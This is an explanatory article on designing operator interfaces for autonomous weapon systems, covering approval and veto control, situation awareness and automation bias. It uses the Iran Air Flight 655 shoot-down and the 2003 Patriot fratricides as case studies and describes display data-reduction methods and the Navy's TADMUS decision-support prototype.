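# Designing user interfaces so human operators of autonomous weapons can understand what the system is doing and why

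## The operator, the weapon and the interface

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Selecting a target means determining which aircraft, vehicle or person to attack, and engaging it means using force against it. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), contains nearly the same definition and counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person can override it while it runs. The operator is the person who activates the weapon, supervises it or can stop it. The commander who orders its use may be a different person.

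Autonomy in this sense does not require artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, and it arguably met the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

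In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) identify the core problem as the user not knowing, when activating the weapon, which specific target it will hit, or when or where. They propose three kinds of control to compensate: limits on the weapon (its target types, area and running time), limits on the surroundings (keeping civilians out), and supervision by a person who can intervene. Supervision depends on the interface, meaning the displays, alerts and controls through which the operator gets information from the system and acts on it.

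No treaty yet defines lethal autonomous weapon systems. On 4 September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed by consensus on a description of them, and in November the parent conference extended the talks by two years. The description is based on what a combination of weapons and technical components can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that, under this description, the parts that make up "the weapon" in a network of sensors, computers and launchers can change from one attack to the next. An operator may therefore be supervising a weapon whose sensors are in a different place from an hour earlier.

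### Remotely piloted weapons and software that recommends

A pilot steers a remotely piloted drone from a distance and decides when it fires, even if software keeps it on course or picks out objects in the video. Software that recommends attacks analyses images and tracks targets, but a person decides whether to fire. Outlook India (2026) distinguishes both from autonomous weapons by whether a person selects the specific target at the time of the attack. Similarly, in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Ioana Puscas (2022) does not consider a weapon autonomous in itself if its software detects and classifies a target but leaves the operator to decide on the attack.

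Real weapons fall close to this line on both sides. Ukraine's defence ministry describes interceptor drones that guide themselves to an incoming drone after an operator has selected it and given the order, so a person chooses the target. A Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may fall on the other side. Operators directed it to the station, and its onboard software then appears to have selected the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. This account comes from Outlook India's report on an investigation by *The New York Times*, which relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and an examination of the wreckage. Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

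The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is harder to draw when the target is a group. Under the American directive, an operator may select a specific group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon that attacks it still counts as semi-autonomous. A model of tank is too broad to count as a specific group. The chair of the UN expert group similarly distinguished a formation that people have identified from a class of objects within which the machine chooses its targets, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then attack them individually. It is also unclear how the brigade would learn that the group it selected had broken up, unless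 a display showed this.

### Approval control and veto control

Under approval control the system attacks only after the operator says yes, while under veto control it attacks unless the operator stops it in time. Military writers often use the terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" for roughly these two arrangements.

The same weapon can run under veto control or approval control. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator watches and can step in, which is veto control. Yet Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, reports that the operator makes the final call on each attack, which is approval control. The difference is the mode, a setting that determines which actions the system takes by itself and which it leaves to the operator. Nobody can therefore tell from the hardware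 alone what the weapon will do next, and an operator who is mistaken about the mode will be mistaken about which actions the weapon will take by itself.

The official American categories are similar to these arrangements but don't match them exactly. A semi-autonomous weapon may choose when to fire at a target the operator has selected. An "operator-supervised" weapon only has to let the operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, which could be well after the first shot.

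The two arrangements also differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. Under approval control, if the operator is distracted or the data link fails, the weapon does not fire, and an incoming missile may get through. Under veto control, the attack goes ahead unless the designers have built the weapon to hold fire when it loses contact. A log of button presses under veto control also can't show whether an operator examined the target and agreed with the attack or was looking the other way, because the operator presses nothing in either case.

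### One cycle through the interface

Puscas uses the international standard for interactive systems, which defines a user interface as all the components that provide information and controls for a person's tasks. In a weapon, these include screens, menus, alarms, switches and touch panels. Information passes both ways between the operator and the system. An operator might enter a target's coordinates, and the system might return its own coordinates and an estimate of the collateral damage.

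A fictional air-defence post illustrates the cycle. It has one supervisor, a screen showing 40 tracks, and a system that can fire by itself. A track is the system's running record of one detected object's position, course, speed and supposed identity. All numbers in the example are also invented.

A radar detects an object 60 kilometres out, and the system opens a new track. Software compares the object's speed, height and course, and any identifying radio signal it sends, with stored profiles and classifies it as a hostile aircraft. The display changes the object's symbol and sounds an alert; under veto control it also counts down to the launch. The supervisor now has to judge whether the classification is right. She may notice that the object is following an air route, look up whether an airliner is due, or call a neighbouring unit. She presses "hold fire". The command travels to the launcher,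 and the display confirms it.

Confirmation of a stop command is easy to get wrong, because a display can confirm that the supervisor pressed the button, that the launcher received the command, or that the launcher has stopped. If the screen shows that the launcher has stopped when the supervisor has only pressed the button, the supervisor will turn to the next track while the countdown continues.

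Information can also be lost at each of the earlier steps. The radar may merge two aircraft into one track, the software may attach the wrong label, and the alert may sound among a dozen others. The supervisor does not see these failures directly and has to infer what is happening from the screen and perhaps a radio.

### Three levels of situation awareness

At the moment of judgement, the supervisor needs what is usually called situation awareness. In the standard account, which Puscas takes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, this means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Her example is a tactical commander facing enemy aircraft. At level 1, the commander perceives the locations, types and capabilities of enemy and friendly forces. At level 2, the commander understands what the arrival of a certain number of enemy aircraft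 in the area means for the objective. At level 3, the commander projects how and where an aircraft will probably attack, based on its position and what it is doing, and only then can decide what to do.

The levels build on one another, and an interface can support the lowest while doing little for the other two. Forty symbols with speeds and headings are level 1 information. Unless the interface helps, the supervisor must work out in her head whether one of them is behaving oddly for an airliner and where it will be in a minute.

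Good displays can improve situation awareness directly, but they cannot make up for a tired supervisor or a poor radar. Puscas also lists stress, workload, frequent task switching, team dynamics and sensor quality as influences on situation awareness.

### Relying on the machine

Situation awareness should also let an operator notice when the software is wrong or can't handle the situation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for or heeding contrary evidence, works against this. It leads operators to approve bad recommendations under approval control and to let bad attacks proceed under veto control.

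Designers aim for calibrated trust, which means that the operator relies on the system as far as its real performance warrants, and no further. An operator who doubts every label will check 40 tracks when only two need checking, and may hold fire against a real missile. Suppose that the software at the invented post labels aircraft correctly 98 times in 100 over open sea and 80 times in 100 near a busy airport. A supervisor with calibrated trust relies on the label at sea and looks for other evidence near the airport. If she knows only an overall average of, say, 95%, she will trust the label too little at sea and far too much near the airport.

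Reliability makes this harder. Puscas describes Endsley's "automation conundrum", in which the more automation a system has, and the better it works, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. Researchers also describe a "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that the tallest trees fall furthest, in which people who depend heavily on a machine that rarely fails cope worst when it does. Part of the trouble is that people cannot stay steadily vigilant while watching a quiet screen for hours. One expert whom Puscas interviewed described command centres where nothing happens until something suddenly does, and the operator must immediately work out what is going on. Text prompts to check the system's status may help a little. Endsley recommends giving operators meaningful work throughout.

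Most of this research concerns older automation with fixed and predictable behaviour, as Puscas acknowledges, and she borrows several lessons from the vehicle industry. She applies it to autonomous weapons because, she argues, automated and autonomous systems often look alike to the user and cause similar problems. That seems right for attention and over-reliance, which depend on human psychology. The comparison is less reliable for software that keeps learning in service, since an operator may have learned how far to trust it before its behaviour changed.

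### What the interface must support

Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who study teamwork between people and robots, reduced the demands on such systems to three properties, which Puscas applies to weapons. Observability means the operator can see the system's status, predictability means she understands its behavior well enough to anticipate it, and directability means she can influence it. At the invented post, the supervisor observes that the system is in veto mode with one launcher out of order, predicts that it will fire at the new track in 20 seconds, and directs it by ordering it to hold. If any one of these properties is missing, the others lose most of their value. For example, a stop button is of little use to an operator who learns of an attack from the noise of the launch.

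The operator needs information about both the weapon system and the outside world. System information covers the mode, the plan, faults and remaining ammunition. World information covers civilian traffic, the location of friendly forces, and current orders. Much of this, such as news of a ceasefire, never reaches the weapon's own sensors. The weapon can therefore be working normally and showing no faults when it is about to attack an airliner.

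The two bodies of information also get mixed up on the screen. When a track disappears, the aircraft may have landed, which is a change in the world, or the radar may have lost it, which is a fault. The display looks the same in both cases.

An operator needs enough of this information to judge, but not so much that she cannot find what matters. At the invented post, looking at each of the 40 tracks for three seconds takes two minutes. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in that time, half the distance at which the radar first detected it. The designers will therefore want to filter the tracks, and perhaps show only the three that the software ranks as most dangerous, which the supervisor can manage. But the ranking comes from the same software whose mistakes she is there to catch. If the software mistakes an airliner for a missile, it puts the airliner at the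 top of her list with the wrong label, and if it mistakes a missile for an airliner, it leaves the missile off the list.

Interfaces can sometimes filter out detail without depriving operators of anything they need. Operators of reconnaissance drones told researchers that they wanted to "fly the camera", and designers responded with interfaces that spared them direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. With weapons, it is harder to say in advance what operators will need. Puscas warns against reading official calls for "readily understandable" interfaces as calls for simple ones, though she does not conclude that displays should be complicated either. Many specialists she cites hold that a simple display only hides the system's complexity from the user.

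Puscas judges that an interface gives operators control only if it suits what they are trying to do and they have the training to use it. Both conditions become harder to meet as weapons become more autonomous. Panels that reveal part of the software's reasoning may reduce misplaced trust, but they give operators more to read, and Puscas thinks they can themselves compromise control. She bases these judgements on the research literature and interviews with eight experts; she ran no trial of a weapon interface. Her most practical conclusion is that, before using a weapon, operators need a sound mental model of what it does by itself, how it normally behaves and, if its software learns, how that behaviour may change.

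## How displays misled crews: Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shoot-downs

Crews of two American air-defence systems were in much the same position as the supervisor at the invented post when they shot down aircraft that posed no threat. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying about 290 people from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

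Neither case matches an autonomous weapon exactly. The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire and turned a key himself, so his ship was under approval control, and it was people who had labelled the airliner a fighter. The Patriot batteries come closer, because their automatic mode was a form of veto control. In both cases the crews thought something was coming at them or at the troops they protected, and they had minutes at most to decide. An operator whose weapon searches for vehicles on land may have longer.

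### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added comments. Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with recordings that a naval laboratory extracted from Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's radar to its computers and missiles. The testimony and the recordings differ most on the airliner's altitude.

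The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus left Bandar Abbas, having opened fire four minutes earlier, at 06:43 GMT. Civil and military aircraft shared the airport, and under a standing order, crews labelled every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". One operator checked the airline timetable when the track appeared, but the flight was leaving 27 minutes late.

| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Aboard the Vincennes |
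|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Crew labels the new track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The track's number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship asks to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
| 06:52 | 22 | 9,200 | Warnings continue; the captain holds fire at 20 miles |
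| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | under 12 | over 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The airliner was approaching the ship, although some later summaries describe it as moving away. The recorded range fell from 47 miles to 8. The airliner climbed throughout and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway, a little over 3 miles from the centreline. Ignoring the ship's own manoeuvres, the recorded ranges and bearings put its path three or four miles to one side of the Vincennes, still well within range of an attack. Fogarty's summary describes a constant bearing, but the recorded bearing held at 25 degrees only until the airliner was 34 miles away, then swung to 18 degrees at 16 miles and 1 degree at 8.

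### How the crew lost the climb

Four large screens, each 42 inches square, faced the captain and his senior officers. They showed each track's position, course and speed with a short text label, but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on a small readout at each console, in a list of about ten items, and only for the track the operator had selected. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the list included course, speed, range and altitude, but not rate of climb. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one. The readout supported the perception part of situation awareness, but operators had to work out the rest themselves.

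In its radio warnings, the crew gave the aircraft's altitude so that the pilot would know which aircraft the ship meant. The altitudes were 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51, and then 9,000 and 10,000 at 06:52. Anyone who had compared them would have seen that the aircraft was climbing.

The altitudes reported to Captain Will Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, roughly 20 seconds before he turned the firing key. Then the tactical information coordinator began reporting over an internal voice channel that the aircraft was descending. Three other operators supported him, though Crowe was not sure they had reached that view independently. The coordinator was already sure he was watching an F-14, and Navy medical experts suggested that he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, an error known as "scenario fulfilment".

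Fogarty also offered a more ordinary explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or may have swapped the two figures on his readout. Because the range was falling, either mistake could have made the aircraft seem to be descending. The aircraft did pass through 7,800 feet, an altitude the crew remembered, but only 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell toward the sea.

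### The F-14 label and the reused track number

The label "F-14" came from a different piece of equipment. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, a system called identification friend or foe. The Airbus answered with code 6760 in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, and Aegis recorded no other reply from it. The identification supervisor had a separate box for querying aircraft by hand. It accepted replies only from a chosen span of distances, called the range gate, which he had to move himself because it did not follow the track he had selected.

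The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the gate stayed over the airport. The box then showed a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. The label did not show that it was based on one brief reading from a box pointed at the wrong place. When an officer jumped up and suggested that the track was a commercial aircraft, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label remained on the screen.

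The reused track number is harder to assess. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. At 06:48 the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131 over a shared data link, and Aegis correctly merged the two tracks under 4131. Three minutes later a British warship, HMS Manchester, transmitted 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. From then on, anyone who looked up the airliner as 4474 would have found the strike aircraft.

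One operator selected 4474, the airliner's old track number, for five seconds at 06:52. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation concluded that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and that therefore no tracks had been mixed up over the data link. That finding does not establish whether the old number confused anyone. Investigators could not recover what the captain, his air-defence adviser and his tactical action officer had selected at their consoles. The strike aircraft that had since been given the number 4474 was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner at 445 or 450 knots, although its recorded speed never rose much above 385. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and five seconds was hardly long enough to show anyone a descent.

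### Why nobody caught the errors

Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats and usually left the console readouts to his operators. He relied on the air-defence adviser beside him, an officer with five years aboard the ship. The adviser's console could show that the airliner was climbing, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking them. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

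The ship's air-warfare coordinator might have been a second check, but he was inexperienced. In the last two minutes he was struggling with his console, pressing the wrong buttons when prompted to select a weapon. The missile operator requested a guidance radar more than 20 times before the request went through. Both had the airliner's track in front of them but were spending much of their attention on the controls.

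The captain of the Sides saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet, judged from its course that it would not come close to his ship, and turned to another track. One of his crew took it for a regular airliner. The Sides was not in the aircraft's path, so a wrong judgement carried less risk for its captain. The U.S. Department of Defense timeline contains no message passing either judgement to the Vincennes. Everyone inside the Vincennes had heard "F-14" over the same voice channels, so agreement among several people about the label was not independent evidence that it was correct.

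### Blaming the screen or the crew

Before the Pentagon published its findings, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that overwrought sailors had misread good radar data. The published report largely supports that account. Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

But the same file contains much of the case against the display. Fogarty recommended giving the large screens an option to show altitude and making the range gate follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the large screens to mark aircraft as "ascending" or "descending". After seeing a mock-up of the control room, he wrote that the captain needed a way to pick out crucial information without looking back and forth between displays. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*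 reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays.

The effects of stress and display design are hard to separate in this case, because a frightened person can easily misread an unmarked number in a list. The adviser's failure is harder to blame on the display, since he had the right number in front of him and did not look at it.

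The senior officers also disagreed about whether the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled anything, since an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack. He did not consider the F-14 label critical either, because an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship from Iran and answering none of its warnings would still have been a suspected enemy. Crowe had earlier repeated these errors in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his first statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had wrongly described the plane as diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor.

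Others have looked for causes outside the control room. A 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* noted that recent studies had focused on stress, and it examined organisational factors instead. Ding (2024), who covers both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shoot-downs, accepts that the crews made mistakes but traces part of the risk to decisions that procurement officials and contractors made about software years earlier. On this view, the operators in 1988 were using a screen that didn't show altitude, supplied by people who had never had to use it under fire.

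### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's missile system against aircraft, cruise missiles and tactical ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a detailed insider's account. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience with such systems and worked on the laboratory's study of the shoot-downs. He is well informed, but he also has a position to defend, because he had warned the Army in an unpublished paper in 1992.

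Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, which is approval control. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and mistaken identity is much more likely. Hawley's early work supported the view that the logic was too "brittle" for these conditions, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

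In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then reduced the experience and training of its crews.

In March 2003 Patriot's software misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as Patriot's own. The rules allowed crews to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and the crew believed the classification. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system without question, and Hawley judges that they did what it had trained them to do.

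Commanders then tried to add a safeguard. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which detected the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

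Because the safeguard kept the launchers on standby, changing them to "ready" was the only step left before an attack, so an order that sounded like preparation gave approval to fire. Hawley leaves open whether the director did not know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He also doubts that the launch crew ever knew it had fired at an aircraft.

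Patriot's displays probably did not help. Years later, Defense News reported that the manufacturer described a redesigned visual control system as the first new look in decades, which suggests that the crews of 2003 were using an old design. Hawley observes that automation often leaves operators with less to do from moment to moment but more status indications to watch. The general in charge at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, described the vigilance problem as almost 24 hours of boredom and then a minute of panic.

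### Would better screens have prevented the deaths?

If the large screen had shown an arrow marked "ascending" for Flight 655, everyone in the room could have seen that the aircraft was climbing for minutes before the coordinator reported that it was descending. That might well have prevented the shoot-down, and the US Navy took the idea seriously and later developed decision-support displays. But the aircraft would still have been approaching the ship from a military airfield, during a gun battle, without answering the ship's warnings. If Crowe was right about how Rogers weighed these facts, the arrow would have made little difference to his decision.

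The case for a better display is strongest for the F/A-18 shoot-down. The director needed to know only that his order would cause a launch, and a screen could have shown this in a few words.

The Tornado case is different, because a sharper screen would have shown the Patriot crew the same wrong classification more clearly. A display could have helped by showing the evidence behind the classification, provided the crew knew how to read it and felt free to disagree. After 2003 the Army began teaching trainees to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications, so some of that evidence may have been available to the earlier crews, who had learned not to ask for it.

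Hawley argues that to stop a bad engagement in automatic mode, operators must know how the software reaches its decisions and where it tends to go wrong. Before 2003, the Army's training consisted largely of what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills", which taught procedures but gave crews little basis for overruling the system. With such a crew, the system behaves as it would with nobody at the console, and Hawley calls it "a de facto fully automated system". A better display does not fix this if operators cannot judge the information it shows.

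The Vincennes case suggests that training alone would not prevent such errors. The ship held the Navy's top readiness ratings and most of its air-defence team was experienced and qualified, although the ship had deployed early, skipped two exercises and never been in combat. Hawley does not claim that training would be enough either. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise nearly autonomous systems, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise complex automation reliably. As of 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened its courses, and similar errors still appeared in tests when events did not follow the script.

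The case for better displays is therefore strongest when the system had the right information but didn't get it to the person deciding, as with the airliner's climb and the batteries' mode. When the software was wrong, as with the Tornado and the false missile track, the crew needed independent evidence, the skill to use it, and time. Software errors matter more for autonomous weapons, because their own software selects the target.

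| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Missing trend | The Vincennes's readouts gave altitude as a single number, and its large screens could not show it live |
| Ambiguous identity | A stray code became the label "F-14"; Patriot's software classified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile |
| Hidden mode | "Bring your launchers to ready" caused a launch because the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode |
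| No independent check | The captain's adviser repeated reports without looking at his readout; the Army had taught Patriot crews not to question the system |
| Too little time | Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds from learning of the possible threat to his decision; ballistic missiles often leave Patriot crews too little time even to ask permission |

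## Choosing what to show when there is too much data

More numbers on the Vincennes's readouts would not have made the airliner's altitude easier to find. Suppose each of the 40 tracks at the invented air-defence post has 12 values, including position, speed, altitude and transponder code. At half a second per value, the supervisor would need four minutes to read all 480 once. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 60 kilometres in that time, so one that the radar detected when she started reading would arrive by the time she finished.

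The designers therefore have to leave some information out or move it into the background before anyone knows which track will matter.

### Starting from the operator's decisions

One way to choose what to show is goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley developed. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, breaks each goal down into decisions, and asks what a person must perceive, understand and predict to make each one. The analyst asks about the job rather than the existing screens, because operators who are thinking about screens tend to describe the ones they already have.

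At the invented post, the supervisor has to decide whether to let the system fire at a track. She must perceive the aircraft's altitude, course and transponder code, understand whether they fit an airliner on that route, and project where it will be in a minute. She can't make that projection from a single altitude reading, so the designers need to show a trend. She also has to decide which track to examine next, which requires comparing tracks. Some values, such as the strength of the radar echo, may not help with any of her decisions. Suppose the analysis leaves five of the 12 values.

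The method can miss information that interviewees don't think to mention. An operator whose weapon has never acted in a mode she didn't expect may not mention the mode, which was what the Patriot director most needed to see in 2003.

After the Vincennes shoot-down, the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme studied how its officers make decisions, concentrating on a warship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. According to *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), 87% of the information exchanges these officers used to assess a situation involved "feature matching", or comparing events with ones they had met before. In 12%, they built a new story to explain what they saw. When choosing an action, they recognised a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement 94% of the time.

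The officers' existing displays worked poorly in demanding simulated missions. Officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, confused climbing aircraft with descending ones, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information. These errors resemble several made aboard the Vincennes in 1988. Because experienced officers made them in a simulator, it is harder to blame the Vincennes errors on one frightened crew.

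### From 480 values to 33

After designers decide which values matter, the software has to further reduce what it shows while the system runs. It merges duplicate detections, groups similar tracks and ranks the others, and it should let the operator see anything it hides with one press.

Two radars often report the same aircraft. The software compares the position, course and speed in the two reports and merges them if they differ by less than set limits. With a limit of one kilometre, it correctly merges two reports that place an airliner 400 metres apart, but it also merges two fighters flying 400 metres apart. With a limit of 200 metres, it shows the fighters separately but shows the airliner twice. When the radars' inaccuracy is as large as the gap between the aircraft, no limit prevents both errors, so the supervisor should be able to open the original reports behind each merged track.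 Merging also frees a track number, and reusing that number soon afterwards, as happened with Flight 655, can confuse operators. At the post, merging removes four duplicates and leaves 36 tracks.

Twenty-four of the aircraft being tracked are airliners on three published routes. The display can show each route as one group, listing the route, the number of aircraft on it, and whether any has left it. But the supervisor then can't see when an airliner begins to dive while staying on its route. The designers can prevent this by having the software take an aircraft out of its group when it leaves a normal range of altitudes or stops answering radio queries, but they have to anticipate each such exception.

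The software ranks the 12 remaining tracks by how soon each could reach the post (distance divided by closing speed). It shows five values for each of the top three and only a symbol, which counts as one value, for each of the other nine.

| Step | What the supervisor sees | Values | Reading time | What she can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 tracks with 12 values each | 480 | 240 seconds | The time to act |
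| Merge duplicates | 36 tracks with 12 values each | 432 | 216 seconds | One of two aircraft flying close together |
| Keep the values her decisions need | 36 tracks with 5 values each | 180 | 90 seconds | A value nobody expected her to need |
| Group | 3 groups with 3 values each; 12 tracks with 5 each | 69 | 34.5 seconds | Odd behaviour by one aircraft in a group |
| Rank | 3 groups with 3 values each; 3 tracks with 5 each; 9 symbols | 33 | 16.5 seconds | A threat that the software ranks low |

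An aircraft at 250 metres per second now covers about four kilometres while the operator reads the screen once, but she depends on the software's ranking. Suppose three jets are 60 kilometres from the post and closing at that speed, so they are 240 seconds away. A slow attack drone is only 15 kilometres away, but at 50 metres per second it needs 300 seconds. The software ranks by arrival time, so the drone comes fourth and appears only as a bare symbol. All four times fall at the same rate, so the drone stays fourth until the jets pass or turn away. If they fly on to the post, it enters the top three with 60 seconds left, three kilometres out.

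A missile mislabeled as an airliner is worse, because it stays hidden inside a group. The supervisor could guard against this with spot checks. Each time she finishes reading the screen, she opens one of the 33 tracks outside the top three and spends 2.5 seconds on its five values. One round then takes 19 seconds, so she completes 12 rounds in the 240 seconds of a fast approach. Her chance of opening the missile's track before it arrives is 12 in 33.

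A second rule that ignores the classification would probably protect her better. For example, the software could ungroup any track that is heading for the post faster than an airliner can fly. This would sometimes move a harmless military jet up the list and take a few seconds of her time. The rule would still miss a threat that flies like an airliner.

### A mathematical test for missing information

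Designers can also ask in formal terms which quantities a display must contain. Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, describe a machine's state as a list of numbers, x, which changes according to

ẋ = Ax + Bu.

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, u is the control input, and A and B are known tables of numbers. The display shows y = Cx. Each row of C defines one quantity the designers could put on the screen, so designing the interface means choosing the rows of C.

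For a chosen set of quantities S, the "user information index" Γ(S) counts the independent dimensions of the state that a user can work out from those quantities and their rates of change. If T is the set of quantities that define the user's task, the designers look for the smallest S that satisfies

Γ(S) = Γ(S ∪ T) and Γ(S) ≥ k.

The equation holds when adding the task quantities to the display would give the user no new information. The number k sets a minimum amount of information, and designers raise k when the user trusts the automation less.

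Vinod and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves along a line and must stay above a minimum speed. Its state consists of its position, velocity, acceleration and camera heading. A user who sees the position can work out the velocity from how the position changes, and the acceleration from how the velocity changes, so Γ is 3. Adding velocity to the display leaves Γ at 3, so position alone passes. A display of acceleration alone fails because its Γ is 1 and adding velocity raises it to 2. The user can't work out the velocity from the acceleration without also knowing the starting speed. Of the 15 possible displays, 12 pass. If k rises to 4, the smallest adequate display shows position and camera heading.

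Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. The 480 values at the invented post allow more than 10^144 combinations. But Γ has diminishing returns, meaning that a new quantity adds no more to a full display than it would to a sparse one. For systems too large to search completely, Vinod and colleagues can therefore build a display by adding the most informative quantity at each step. They prove a limit on how much larger the resulting display can be than the smallest possible one. They applied their methods to a standard model of a power grid with 118 nodes.

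This test's assumptions suit a power grid better than a weapon. It assumes that the user can work out rates of change from what is on the screen. The Vincennes's consoles met that standard, because an operator who can see an aircraft's altitude can, in principle, work out whether it is climbing. The test also assumes that the automation follows the user's instructions correctly, but weapons have human supervisors partly because the automation may not. The mathematics also requires a known, linear system, and a hostile pilot doesn't behave like one. A display can therefore pass the test without being understood by its operator, though a failure is a useful warning that some necessary information is missing.

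The trust condition could be harmful in an autonomous weapon. Vinod and colleagues focus on the problems of too little trust, so the condition allows a sparser display for users who trust the automation more. An operator with automation bias would then get the least information to help them notice a mistake.

### What the Navy built and tested

The TADMUS designers started from the officers' decisions and built a prototype to work alongside the ship's existing displays. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the prototype's six parts.

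| Part | What it showed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, clearly labelled | Reading one track quickly |
| Track history | The track's past and present movement, with the weapon ranges of both sides | Deciding fast whether to fire |
| Response manager | The earliest and latest useful moment for each planned action | Remembering what to do and when |
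| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a threat, and the assumptions behind each view | Judging an ambiguous track |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares for eight values that did or did not fit a known threat | Matching a track to a familiar type |
| Priority list and alerts | Tracks in order of urgency, with the next action and latest alert for each | Noticing neglected tracks |

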